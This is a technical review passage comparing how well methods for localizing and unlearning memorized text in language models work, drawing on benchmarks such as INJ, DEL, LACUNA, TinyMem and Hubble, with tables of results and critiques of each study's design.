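Oracle does better than Random in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. On a second measure, the quality of forgetting when general performance has dropped to 95 percent of its starting value, Oracle does better in five and worse in three. None of the 16 differences is statistically significant, and the smallest p-value is 0.31. A repeat with 2,025 artificial personal records, which are closer to LACUNA's material, gave 0.482 for Oracle and 0.473 for Random ($p = 0.44$).

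High p-values don't prove that two conditions are equal. With five seeds and the spread that Lee and colleagues report for WGA on Llama, a true difference of about 0.03 could easily go undetected. But the choice of objective changes the area by as much as 0.13 on Llama and 0.20 on OLMo, so any benefit from knowing the right neurons is small by comparison.

The algebra of the feed-forward layer shows how the wrong neurons can do the job. Suppose planting changed the output vectors in a region $P$ by $\delta_i$. At token $t$, this shifts the layer's output by $\sum_{i\in P} h_{i,t}\,\delta_i$. Unlearning in another region $R$ changes the vectors there by $\varepsilon_j$, and the output returns to its old value if

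$$\sum_{j\in R} h_{j,t}\,\varepsilon_j = -\sum_{i\in P} h_{i,t}\,\delta_i$$

A single active neuron in $R$ is enough to satisfy the equation for one token. Satisfying it for every token in the forget set at once is harder, but each layer has many vectors to adjust, and an approximate solution may be enough. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained each region to make the output of every feed-forward layer match that of the model that had never seen the forget set. The random region reproduced those outputs about as well as the planted one.

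Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of parameters, and their experiment supports this for the model's outputs. In the Random condition, though, every $\delta_i$ is still in the weights after unlearning, offset by an opposing change. They did not run a resurfacing test, where cancelled and erased memories would be most likely to differ.

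Lee and colleagues also tested three actual localization methods on models that had learned all 4,000 answers with every weight free to change. The methods were Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE, which favours weights that help forgetting and interfere little with retention. On both models, NPO gave a better trade-off when applied to a random 10 percent of the output vectors than to the 10 percent that any of the three methods ranked highest. On OLMo, the areas were 0.582 for Random and between 0.508 and 0.542 for the three methods. The researchers had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE to score whole vectors, but when they repeated the test on Llama with WAGLE's original scoring of single weights, it again did no better than a random choice.

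*CLUE* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that methods based on localization preserve much more general ability than methods that fine-tune the whole model, and attributes this to leaving unrelated neurons unchanged. But changing fewer weights may do less damage regardless of where they are. Separating that effect from good localization requires a comparison with changes to a random region of the same size.

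### How far the two studies conflict

The studies largely agree on the model's outputs. SimNPO in LACUNA and the Random condition of Lee and colleagues both suppress planted answers without targeting the weights that learned them. The studies disagree about the benefits of targeting those weights. Boglioni and colleagues find that it reduces collateral damage and, for email addresses, resurfacing, while Lee and colleagues find no better trade-off between forgetting and retention.

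Part of the difference may come from how each study stored the people or authors to retain. LACUNA put them in separate weights, so OracleGrad can change the forget weights without directly overwriting the retained details. Lee and colleagues trained the retain set into the whole model, including the vectors that later stored the forget set, so their Oracle condition risks damaging retained answers just as much as their Random condition does. Ordinary models are not designed to keep the two sets separate, so Lee and colleagues' setup is probably closer to ordinary practice in this respect.

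The comparison in LACUNA also changes several things at once. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective, its learning rate on the larger model, and how many and which weights it may change. Its small loss on MMLU could come from leaving at least 85 percent of the weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues vary only the region, but they plant their facts by brief fine-tuning in feed-forward layers, while LACUNA plants details in both attention and feed-forward layers by training on billions of tokens. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the attention components important for a task shift much more during fine-tuning than the feed-forward ones, so results from feed-forward layers may not carry over to attention.

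Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They planted facts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter (a set of small add-on matrices). A localization score distinguished the two routes with an AUC of 0.98. They then ran NPO through each route. The route that had stored the fact gave the better result for only 17 of 36 facts, which seems like strong evidence that a fact's location is no guide to unlearning it.

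However, the adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36, regardless of where the fact was planted. If half the facts were planted through each route, as the 18 pairs in the experiment suggest, the number of matches could only have been 17 or 19. This result shows that unlearning was easier through one route than the other, and that this difference outweighed any benefit from using the route used to plant the fact, but it doesn't show that the benefit was zero.

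Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing which feed-forward neurons to change in the 7-billion-parameter LACUNA model. They scored each by the amount forgotten minus the damage done. A random choice came last under SimNPO and second to last under NPO, in contrast to Lee and colleagues' result. The neurons all contain similar shares of planted weights, so the better choices must have had some other advantage. The best choice under NPO came eighth under SimNPO, so the ranking also depended on the objective. The comparison did not include choosing the planted weights themselves.

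The missing experiment would run OracleGrad's objective on LACUNA twice, once on the forget mask and once on an equal number of random weights outside all six masks. Both runs would spare the retain weights. Each would need its own tuning, the second would need repeating with several random draws, and the two would need comparing at equal levels of forgetting. If the model changed at the forget mask leaked fewer details after further training, Boglioni and colleagues would be right that erasure depends on location, and Lee and colleagues' finding would hold only for outputs before an attack. If both models leaked equally, OracleGrad's resistance would have to come from its objective or from the small number of weights it changes. Repeating both runs with the forget and retain groups planted in the same weights would show how much of OracleGrad's low collateral damage came from storing them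 apart.

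## Sequences planted through the training data

INJ, LACUNA and Lee and colleagues' experiment all fix in advance which weights can store the planted text. Researchers can instead mix new text into the training data, choose how often and when it appears, and let every weight change. Training then determines where the text is stored, as it does for ordinary text. The text can be stored in attention layers as well as feed-forward layers, and a single sequence can be spread across the whole model.

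Planting a sequence through the training data is closer to how a real model memorizes a phone number, but it doesn't reveal which weights store the sequence. Experimenters therefore usually test a localization method by switching off the neurons or weights it selects, then measuring how much of the planted text the model can still reproduce and how well it handles other text.

Removing a fact by editing certain weights is weaker evidence that the fact was stored there than a match with the weights where it was planted. Lee and colleagues suppressed planted answers about as well by retraining neurons that had never stored them as by retraining the neurons that had. *AI Engram* (2026) nevertheless infers location from removal, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. Editing only the query and key matrices in attention and the gate matrices in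 the feed-forward layers removed the facts as well as editing every layer did. Editing everything except those matrices removed almost nothing. The paper concludes that the memory is in those matrices, but the experiment shows only that this editing procedure has to change them to work. A different procedure might remove the facts by editing other weights.

### Noise and triggers in small models

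*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced TinyMem, a set of GPT-2-style models with 418,000 to 9.6 million parameters. Some learn number sequences, such as repeated multiplication by 7, and the others learn from Wikipedia. The models are so small that the researchers could run about 103,000 removal experiments on them.

The researchers planted two kinds of text in the training data. For the first, called noise, they took 1,000 training sequences and shifted some of the entries by one, so that 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. To test the model, they give it the first 50 tokens of the unaltered sequence and check whether the next 50 tokens it generates exactly match the altered one. No rule predicts where the changes fall, so a match means the model has memorized the sequence.

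For the second kind, they chose a trigger and replaced everything after it with a single repeated token. In the number models, they tested this on sequences held out of training, so a model that passes has learned a rule that works on new sequences rather than memorized a text.

Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 ways of preventing or removing this memorization. Eleven, including the five methods from INJ, select neurons or weights and set them to zero. Three others train the model further. In the four-layer models, training on a mixture of ordinary data and corrected versions of the planted sequences removed all the planted text in every setting and preserved performance better than any of the eleven. It was much slower, taking about an hour for the Wikipedia models, but it required no localization.

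### A mask trained to remove the text

The best of the eleven was BalancedSubnet, a new method that works on individual weights. It gives each weight a trainable score and removes a fixed share of the weights in each layer, starting with the highest scores. It then adjusts the scores to minimize

$$w\,\ell_{\text{other}} - (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{planted}}$$

where both losses come from the model with the selected weights removed. The first is its loss on a sample of other text and the second its loss on the planted sequences. The minus sign means that training tries to make the second loss large. The researchers tried values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for $w$. Because removal is all-or-nothing, the program calculates gradients as if each score affected the output smoothly. The model's own weights stay frozen.

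Slimming and Hard Concrete look for neurons that are enough to keep the recitation going, while BalancedSubnet looks for weights whose removal stops it. The difference matters when parts of the model can replace each other. In the earlier example of two interchangeable neurons, switching off the one that Hard Concrete keeps would not stop the recitation. BalancedSubnet's objective rewards removing both, so it selects both if training finds that combination.

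However, this objective is very close to the measure Sakarvadia and colleagues use to judge the results. A method trained to ruin the planted text and spare other text should do well on a test of those two things, wherever the text is stored. BalancedSubnet also had more chances to succeed, because the researchers tried up to 72 combinations of settings for it, compared with 18 for each mask method from INJ and 5 for Activations.

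### The ranking under removal

The table gives the percentage of planted sequences that the model still reproduces, followed by its performance on other text. Performance is accuracy in percent for the number models and perplexity for the rest. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The TinyMem results are for four-layer models. The two Pythia columns each use 505 sequences that the model memorized in ordinary training, rather than planted sequences.

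| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, trigger | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, trigger | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 34.7 / 97.0 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 13.1 / 56.9 | 100 / 63.2 | 53.5 / 22.0 | 89.3 / 19.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1 / 96.1 | 0.0 / 96.8 | 0.0 / 57.2 | 0.0 / 71.9 | 9.1 / 23.0 | 6.5 / 22.7 |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1 / 94.7 | 0.2 / 96.9 | 0.0 / 69.9 | 100 / 63.0 | 8.7 / 31.8 | 13.7 / 27.0 |
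| Slimming | 3.0 / 90.3 | 25.3 / 96.0 | 0.0 / 62.1 | 100 / 63.0 | 31.9 / 23.2 | 58.0 / 20.1 |
| Activations | 0.0 / 87.4 | 0.0 / 96.4 | 0.0 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.2 | 8.9 / 27.9 | 7.1 / 25.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.6 / 87.7 | 0.0 / 95.5 | 0.0 / 64.5 | 100 / 63.1 | not run | not run |
| Zero-Out | 29.3 / 92.9 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 0.0 / 57.3 | 100 / 63.0 | not run | not run |

BalancedSubnet's advantage carried over to the larger models. In Pythia 2.8B it removed about as much memorization as Hard Concrete but raised perplexity by 5 percent, compared with 44 percent for Hard Concrete. In Pythia 6.9B it raised perplexity by 17 percent. These results required removing roughly 2 to 10 percent of the weights. In Pythia 2.8B even 2 percent is 56 million weights, or more than 100,000 for each sequence, so Sakarvadia and colleagues describe the removal too favorably when they call it precise.

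The INJ methods rank quite differently on these sequences. On known weights, the two mask methods led and Activations usually came last. To choose each method's best setting on Pythia, Sakarvadia and colleagues added the percentage change in memorization to the percentage change in perplexity, so a lower sum is better. For the results in the table, the sum is −56 and −61 for Activations on the two Pythia models, −39 and −46 for Hard Concrete, and −35 and −32 for Slimming. By this measure, Activations beats both mask methods on the same two Pythia models where it found fewer planted neurons than they did.

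Hard Concrete, the best method on INJ, also does the most damage of the five on Wikipedia noise. Zero-Out does the least, followed by Activations. Hard Concrete does much better in the number models, where it removes nearly all the triggers with almost no damage and keeps the highest accuracy of the five on noise, though it leaves 9 percent of the altered sequences in place. On Pythia, Slimming damages other text less than Hard Concrete does because it removes far less of the memorized text. Zero-Out barely reduces either kind of planted text in the number models, perhaps because other neurons can take over from each one it tests. Integrated Gradients removes nearly all the planted text from those models but lowers their accuracy on noise by 9 points.

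Part of the disagreement must arise because a removal test counts any neuron that the recitation depends on as correct, whereas INJ counts only the planted ones. Switching off the large contributions that Activations selects can easily disrupt a recitation even if the text is stored elsewhere.

The procedures differ too. INJ ranks neurons for one sentence at a time, while TinyMem removes a whole collection of sequences from one model, usually by switching off 4 to 6 percent of the neurons. Each method is also reported at only one setting, tuned separately for that method. If Slimming had to remove as much text as Hard Concrete did, its perplexity might rise as much.

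The comparison lacks a row for randomly chosen neurons, which it needs because exact recitation is fragile. If removing some neurons left the model with a 95 percent chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all 50 right would be $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 percent. Slight damage anywhere in the model could therefore look like nearly complete removal. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) encountered this fragility by accident in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They couldn't reproduce the recitation for 10 to 20 percent of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorized by Pythia, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

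Testing a single prompt is not enough to show that a passage has been removed, because the model may still recite it from another prompt. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by trying to remove memorized passages from the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. After they pruned 0.1 percent of its neurons with Chang and colleagues' code, the model reproduced an average of 4 tokens of a passage when given its original prompt. The longest match rose to 14 tokens when they moved the end of the prompt or shortened it, and to 11 when they replaced words with similar ones. The two higher figures are the best of about a thousand prompts per passage, so some increase would come from the extra attempts alone.

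### Matched models with and without the text

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues continue training a Pythia checkpoint twice on the same data, except that in one run they replace some of the examples with new passages at regular intervals. The other run produces a control model, which approximates what the first model would have been without the passages. The passages are 100 extracts of 256 tokens each, published after the cutoff of Pythia's training data, and copies of those extracts with their tokens shuffled.

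Huang and colleagues then looked for the internal states that trigger a memorized passage. As the model recited the passage, they replaced its state at one layer and one prompt token with a state from unrelated text. If the next memorized token changed, it depended on the replaced state. Many tokens did not depend on the prompt in this way. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket, and an object on its verb. The researchers found no state in the prompt that encoded the whole passage.

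In a second test, they copied states from the model that had seen the passages into the control model, using a pair with 160 million parameters. They examined 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized sequences and excluded about a quarter of them because the control already predicted them. Copying the final layer's state produced the next memorized token in 85 percent of cases, but copying states at a single layer almost never produced four memorized tokens in a row.

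To see how much a feed-forward layer's own weights contributed, they calculated

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate at which the control produces the memorized token when it receives the other model's output for that layer. For $p_{\text{in}}$, it receives only the layer's input and calculates the output with its own weights. For $p_{\text{none}}$, it receives neither, only the states that bypass the layer. If the three rates were 35, 25 and 10 percent, $R$ would be 15/25, or 0.6, meaning that weights not trained on the passage could reproduce 60 percent of the layer's effect. They made the same calculation for attention. Most layers scored above 0.5. The lowest values, around 0.3, were in feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4.

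These results show that the triggering states are distributed across tokens and that recitation relies heavily on general language ability. Huang and colleagues take them as evidence against the idea that memorized text comes from specific weights, but the results don't show how many weights the planted text changed. Recitation in INJ also relies on the frozen weights, even though planting changed only a few weights. A high $R$ in an upper layer might mean only that the lower layers had already put the necessary information into its input. The low values in layers near the bottom are compatible with storage concentrated there, and Eichin and colleagues also found the lower layers most involved when they traced how training updates affected ordinary memorized text.

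Matched models could support a more direct test. The experimenter could copy the control's weights into the other model one layer at a time and record when the recitation stops. This would test the effect of the weights themselves, not only of internal states. It would not show exactly which weights store the sequence, because replacing even a few training examples slightly changes weights throughout the model.

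Comparing matched models already provides something close to ground truth about which individual tokens a model has learned. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) subtract a reference model's log-probability for each token from the target model's. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a high probability, so the difference is near zero, while the digits score highly only if the target has learned them. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the top 10 percent of positions accounted for 30 to 89 percent of the total positive difference.

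They tested the measure on pairs of models in which only one had been trained on a given sequence. Scores from one pair of 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models identified the tokens that gained most from exposure in the 6.9-billion-parameter size with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.48 for the target's confidence alone. This matters for localization because Zero-Out and the mask methods average their loss over every token of the suffix, including those the model would have predicted anyway. Restricting the loss to tokens that a control model cannot predict might help these methods better separate the neurons behind the memorized text from those behind ordinary grammar.

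### Hubble

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) extend the matched design to full pretraining runs in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, once with inserted texts and once without. The insertions include book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though they used fewer of these levels for some of the smaller collections. Together, the copies make up only 0.08 percent of the smaller training set. Six other 1-billion-parameter models received the insertions only during a particular half or quarter of training.

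The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could identify a missing personal detail almost every time after seeing only 16 copies of a biography, if the prompt gave the rest of the biography. The same number of copies generally left a weaker memory when the training data contained five times as much other text. The final model no longer showed any measurable memory of texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run.

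Wei and colleagues suggest using the biographies to investigate whether knowledge is localized in particular weights, but they don't run localization methods, and it is unclear whether anyone has since. They tested three unlearning methods on the larger model, trying to remove half of the texts that had appeared 256 times and keep the other half. All three methods damaged the texts they were supposed to keep.

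The same split would be good for testing how specific a localization method is. An experimenter could locate the neurons for a biography that has 256 copies in the training data, switch them off, and test the model on the biographies in the other half. Running the method on a biography with zero copies would provide a baseline.

### How the choice of planted text affects the test

How often a text is repeated in training partly determines whether the model memorizes it, and only memorized texts can be located. In TinyMem's Wikipedia models, the 1,000 altered sequences appeared 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, with 250 sequences at each level, and the model memorized only 13 percent of them. The removal results therefore probably describe the most repeated sequences. Huang and colleagues found that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia could recite at most about 12 tokens of a passage it had seen once,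 when trained with a much smaller batch than in its original training.

Repeated text may also end up in different weights from rare text. Eichin and colleagues compared memorized sequences that appeared more than five times in Pythia's training data with those that appeared up to five times. Updates from other training text tended to undo memorization of the repeated sequences, so the model had to be trained on them again to retain them. The same updates had almost no effect on the rare sequences on average. The study used only 32 sequences per group and simulated the updates at saved checkpoints, but it suggests that a ranking of methods based on repeated text may not hold for text that appeared once, such as a phone number.

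INJ plants its sentence after all other training has finished, so no later updates overwrite it. Sequences planted earlier survive only if later updates don't erase them or further copies restore them. Hubble's timing models could show whether this affects localization, by comparing texts planted in the last quarter of training with equally well-memorized texts planted throughout the run. Models also memorize better as training goes on. Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints generally recited longer stretches of the same passages after the same number of exposures, perhaps because they could already predict more of each passage and had less to store.

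The oddness of the text could affect the result in a similar way. Pythia usually memorized the original passages better than the shuffled ones. With natural text, a localization method may pick out neurons that supply the predictable parts. General language ability helps less with a shuffled passage, so the neurons that store the passage might be easier to separate from the rest, but success there would be weaker evidence that the method works on natural sentences.

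Triggers are a more extreme case, because none of the five INJ methods removed them from the four-layer Wikipedia model, although three removed nearly all of them from the number model. The tuning rule heavily penalized settings that removed nothing, so switching off up to 10 percent of the neurons probably never worked. This may be partly because the INJ methods switch off only feed-forward neurons, and attention can keep copying the repeated token once it has appeared. That can't be the whole explanation, because five other methods that work on individual weights, and so are not confined to feed-forward neurons, also left at least 93 percent of the triggers working. Only BalancedSubnet removed them all, and it raised perplexity from 63 to 72.

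## Whether the results hold for knowledge learned in ordinary training

DEL, the second benchmark from Chang and colleagues, tests the same five localization methods on text that models memorized in ordinary training. Because no one knows in advance which neurons store this text, the experimenters run a method on one memorized sequence, switch off the neurons the method ranks highest, and measure what the model can no longer recite. If those neurons store that sequence and little else, the model should still be able to recite the other text it memorized after losing that sequence.

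For the two Pythia models, Chang and colleagues could search the training data. They sampled 102,400 passages and gave each model the first 32 tokens of each. A passage qualified if the model predicted at least 90 percent of the next 48 tokens correctly when given the true text before each one, and if the continuation it generated on its own was within 20 single-character edits of the original. They then removed repetitive passages and near-duplicates. This left 500 to 1,000 passages for each model, under 1 percent of the sample, and they kept 505.

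They had no access to GPT-2 XL's training data, and fewer than ten passages from public collections met the same criteria, so they looked for text that the model was likely to have memorized. They found 105 sequences, including 31 quotations, 9 poems and 11 ordered lists such as the signs of the zodiac. The GPT-2 XL results therefore cover only text that the researchers thought to look for, rather than a random sample of memorized text like the one used for the Pythia models.

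### Switching off the chosen neurons

For each target sequence, the experimenters switch off the top 0.1 or 0.5 percent of neurons in every layer except the lowest, where knockouts damage all recitation. In the largest Pythia, 0.5 percent is about 2,500 neurons. They then measure accuracy on the target and on all the other memorized sequences, and perplexity on 2,048 ordinary passages. Accuracy is the percentage of suffix tokens that the model ranks first when given the correct preceding text, and it is nearly 100 percent before the knockouts.

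The table gives the results for the largest Pythia at 0.5 percent. The falls are in percentage points, and the ratio is the fall on the target divided by the fall on the other sequences.

| Neurons chosen by | Fall on target | Fall on other memorized text | Ratio | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 | 3.9 | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 | 4.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 0.37 |
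| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 1 | 0.02 |

Removing random neurons barely lowers accuracy on the target text. Even removing those chosen by Activations, the method with the smallest effect on the target, lowers it over a hundred times as much. All four methods also lower accuracy more on the target than on other memorized text, so the neurons each one finds are at least partly specific to the target.

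Judged by the target alone, Hard Concrete is clearly best. Judged by the ratio, Integrated Gradients comes first and Hard Concrete third. Integrated Gradients has the highest ratio in the other two models as well, though only by a hair in GPT-2 XL:

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 11.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Slimming | 9.0 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Zero-Out | 9.6 | 10.4 | not run |
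| Integrated Gradients | 12.0 | 14.4 | 6.6 |
| Activations | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The ratio slightly disadvantages methods that remove a lot, because the neurons at the top of a list tend to be the most specific. Comparing methods at about the same amount of forgetting is fairer. In the largest Pythia, removing the 0.1 percent of neurons ranked highest by Hard Concrete lowers accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 points on the other sequences. Integrated Gradients has a similar effect at 0.5 percent, with drops of 32.3 and 4.9 points. Hard Concrete is slightly more specific here, as it is in GPT-2 XL. In Pythia 2.8B, Integrated Gradients is clearly better, with drops of 30.3 and 2.1 points, compared with 29.0 and 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

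Slimming does not recover in the same way. In Pythia 2.8B, the target falls 17.4 points and the others fall 3.3 with Slimming's top 0.1 percent, compared with 16.7 and 0.9 for Integrated Gradients. Specificity therefore changes the order of the methods but does not simply reverse it.

When Hard Concrete's list for the largest Pythia grows from 0.1 to 0.5 percent of neurons, damage to the target rises by 28.5 points and damage to the other sequences by 10.9. The added neurons therefore do 2.6 times as much damage to the target as to the other sequences, compared with 7.7 times for the first 0.1 percent. The INJ results give reason to expect this drop. When Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 0.1 percent of this model's vectors and had Hard Concrete select 0.5 percent, only about one in six of the selected neurons was a planted one. If its lists for naturally memorized text are similar,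 most of the neurons that DEL switches off have little to do with the target.

The accuracy scores can also understate both the damage to other sequences and the forgetting of the target. An average fall of 14.7 points leaves the other sequences with about 7 wrong tokens out of 48. If those errors were spread evenly, the model could recite hardly any of the sequences word for word, even with an accuracy of about 85 percent. A model that had never seen the target would still guess some of its tokens correctly, and Huang and colleagues found that their control model already predicted about a quarter of the tokens they examined. An accuracy of 42 percent on the target might therefore be close to complete forgetting, but DEL has no control model to measure how close.

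### Confusion among related texts

A fall of 14.7 points could also mean that a quarter of the other sequences lost as much as the target and the rest lost nothing. Chang and colleagues checked which sequences each knockout damaged in GPT-2 XL. When they switched off the neurons they had found with Hard Concrete for one mailing address, the model also lost large parts of other addresses. Knockouts for poems, Shakespeare and the Bible also damaged one another's text. One small set of neurons affected the model's recall of both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

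Hard Concrete may be imprecise and also pick neurons that help with street numbers and postcodes in general. Or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect famous lines from different poems and books, so GPT-2 may have seen such lines together many times. If the model does use the same neurons for related texts, no method could find separate neurons for each one.

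The other methods show similar patterns of confusion. Their agreement is only weak evidence for shared storage because, although they calculate their scores in quite different ways, none of them compares the target with any other text. A method like BalancedSubnet, which trains its mask to spare other text, would give a better test. If it still couldn't remove one address while sparing the rest, shared storage would become much more likely. One could also plant two addresses in separate neurons of the same model, so that shared storage could not explain any confusion between them.

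Chang and colleagues also note that it is debatable whether losing related texts should count as collateral damage. Someone removing a poet's collected works might not mind if a knockout aimed at one poem removed several, but someone removing one person's address needs all the other addresses to remain intact.

INJ cannot settle whether related texts share storage, because each copy of the model holds only one planted sentence.

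### What the agreement between INJ and DEL is worth

When the methods are judged by damage to the target, their ranking on DEL is much like their ranking on INJ. The two mask methods come first, followed by Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients, then Activations. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that both benchmarks reflect the same underlying ability.

Four of the 120 possible orders of five methods fit that description, so a random order would match it about once in 30 times. But the five methods aren't independent. Slimming and Hard Concrete are two ways of training the same kind of mask, and Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients often score alike. Counting each pair as one entry leaves three entries and six possible orders, so a random order would match about once in six times, which makes the match weak evidence.

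The agreement is also incomplete. With 0.1 percent of the vectors planted, Activations finds more of them than Integrated Gradients does in both Pythia models, but on DEL it damages the target least in both. Sakarvadia and colleagues removed whole collections of memorized text from the same two sizes of Pythia and got yet another ranking, with Activations ahead of both mask methods.

The mask methods would probably lead on both benchmarks even if they were poor at finding storage.

 

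Both benchmarks favour neurons with a large effect on the model's loss on the target. INJ plants a sentence by lowering the model's loss on it. DEL measures accuracy on the target, which tends to fall as the loss rises. The mask methods also search for neurons that keep that loss low. Neurons used for hundreds of different texts can have a large effect on the loss for one of them, so switching them off will ruin accuracy on the target whether or not they store it.

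INJ does penalize such neurons to some extent, because each one on the list takes a place that a planted neuron could have had. But Chang and colleagues compare INJ only with the results for DEL's target sequences, since INJ has no other sequences to protect. The two benchmarks no longer agree when DEL's other sequences are included. For example, Integrated Gradients has the best ratio in the largest Pythia model, but on INJ it finds far fewer of that model's planted neurons than Hard Concrete does. Together, the benchmarks are fair evidence that mask methods find influential neurons for both planted and natural text, but they don't show that the influential neurons in an ordinary model are the ones that store the text.

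### Natural text and general language ability

Restoring the old values of INJ's planted vectors removes the sentence cleanly, but there may be no equally clean way to remove text learned in ordinary training. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested this by training small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one setting, they repeated 100 of the stories 128 times. In the other, they attached strings of random tokens (canaries) to 100 stories and repeated those. Both models also saw 20,000 stories once each.

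Ghosal and colleagues then used pruning and Integrated Gradients to find the neurons behind the repeated text, and switched those neurons off. Integrated Gradients removed memorized canaries very effectively and did little harm to the model's performance on new stories. It was less effective at removing repeated stories, and both methods did more harm to performance on new stories in that case. The researchers call this entanglement, meaning the model memorizes natural text with the same mechanisms it uses for language in general.

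They also prove, for a simplified linear network and under certain assumptions, that training does not arrive at the separated solution. A single linear layer is enough to see why. Suppose its input for a memorized story is $x = s + n$, where $s$ consists of features that ordinary stories also use and $n$, at right angles to it, is peculiar to this story. If the output has to shift by $e$, gradient descent changes the weights by

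$$\Delta W = \frac{e\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2} = \frac{e\,s^\top + e\,n^\top}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}$$

Gradient descent changes the weights along both $s$ and $n$, in proportion to their lengths. If $s$ is three times as long as $n$, nine-tenths of the shift goes through the shared features, and undoing it disturbs every story that uses them. A change along $n$ alone could have produced the same shift without affecting other stories. Random tokens share fewer features with ordinary stories, so undoing the shift for a canary disturbs those stories less.

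However, part of the measured gap may come from the scoring. Ghosal and colleagues measure forgetting by how much the loss on the repeated text rises. The loss on a forgotten story should rise only to about the level of any new story, while the loss on a canary's random tokens can rise much higher, to about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000. A canary can therefore score as more forgotten than a story even when both are completely forgotten. Comparing each text's loss with its loss in a model not trained on it would correct for this.

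Canaries are an easier test than prose, so a method that works on canaries may fail on prose. The same concern applies to LACUNA's driver's licence numbers, which are more like canaries than sentences. INJ is a better test in this respect because it plants natural definitions, but the planted change does not share its weights with other learning.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried to force the separation with gradient masking, so that repeated stories updated one set of feed-forward neurons (the memorization neurons) and all other stories updated the rest. The model learned language noticeably worse. Switching off the memorization neurons also harmed its performance on new stories, and the harm grew as training went on. Those neurons had never trained on the unrepeated stories, but the other neurons had come to depend on them. LACUNA keeps its planted weights active during training on ordinary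 text, so its other weights could come to depend on them too. Even someone who knew exactly where training put a text might not know how to remove it without harming the model.

Their own solution, the memorization sink, gives each repeated text a set of neurons that are active only when the model trains on that text. All texts also update a shared set. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, and general performance was no worse than with standard training. The rest of the gap must come from the shared neurons, so sinks would be an incomplete answer key for testing localization methods, though a more natural one than INJ's frozen network.

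### The same fact in different tasks

INJ tests recall only by having the model recite a sentence from its first token. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) reports that a model may depend on different parameters for the same fact when the form of the question changes. Its tasks include open questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements about facts such as the capital of France.

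For each pairing of a fact with a task, they trained a mask over the model's attention heads and feed-forward neurons. The objective had three main requirements:

- Switching off the selected parts should bring the model down to chance on that pairing.
- Copying the activations of those parts into a prompt with "France" replaced by placeholder letters should bring the answer back.
- Neither step should affect the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task.

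A penalty kept the selection small. For countries' official languages in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target pairing by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the task. No other result changed by more than 8 percent. Copying the activations recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. All of these scores come from wordings that were not used to train the masks. The selections for different tasks hardly overlapped, even when Elhelo and colleagues dropped a rule that forced them to differ.

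The training history of OLMo 3 also suggests that models don't keep each fact in one place. If they did, once a model could retrieve a fact in one task, it should be able to retrieve it in any other task it had learned. This prediction failed for 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable pairings in the 7-billion-parameter model, and for 50.3 percent in the 32-billion-parameter one. But a task counted as learned once the model could answer for a quarter of the facts, so some failures may only mean that the model was still bad at the task.

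The masks don't show where the facts are stored either. Suppose a model stores "France, Paris" once, in layer 5, and neurons in layer 20 turn the retrieved answer into the right option number for a multiple-choice question. If some of these layer 20 neurons respond only to Paris, switching them off would break only that pairing. Copying their activations would restore the answer, because the activations already carry what layer 5 retrieved. A mask of these neurons would then pass all three tests without including the part of layer 5 that stores the fact. Elhelo and colleagues caution that the selected parts may not encode the whole fact.

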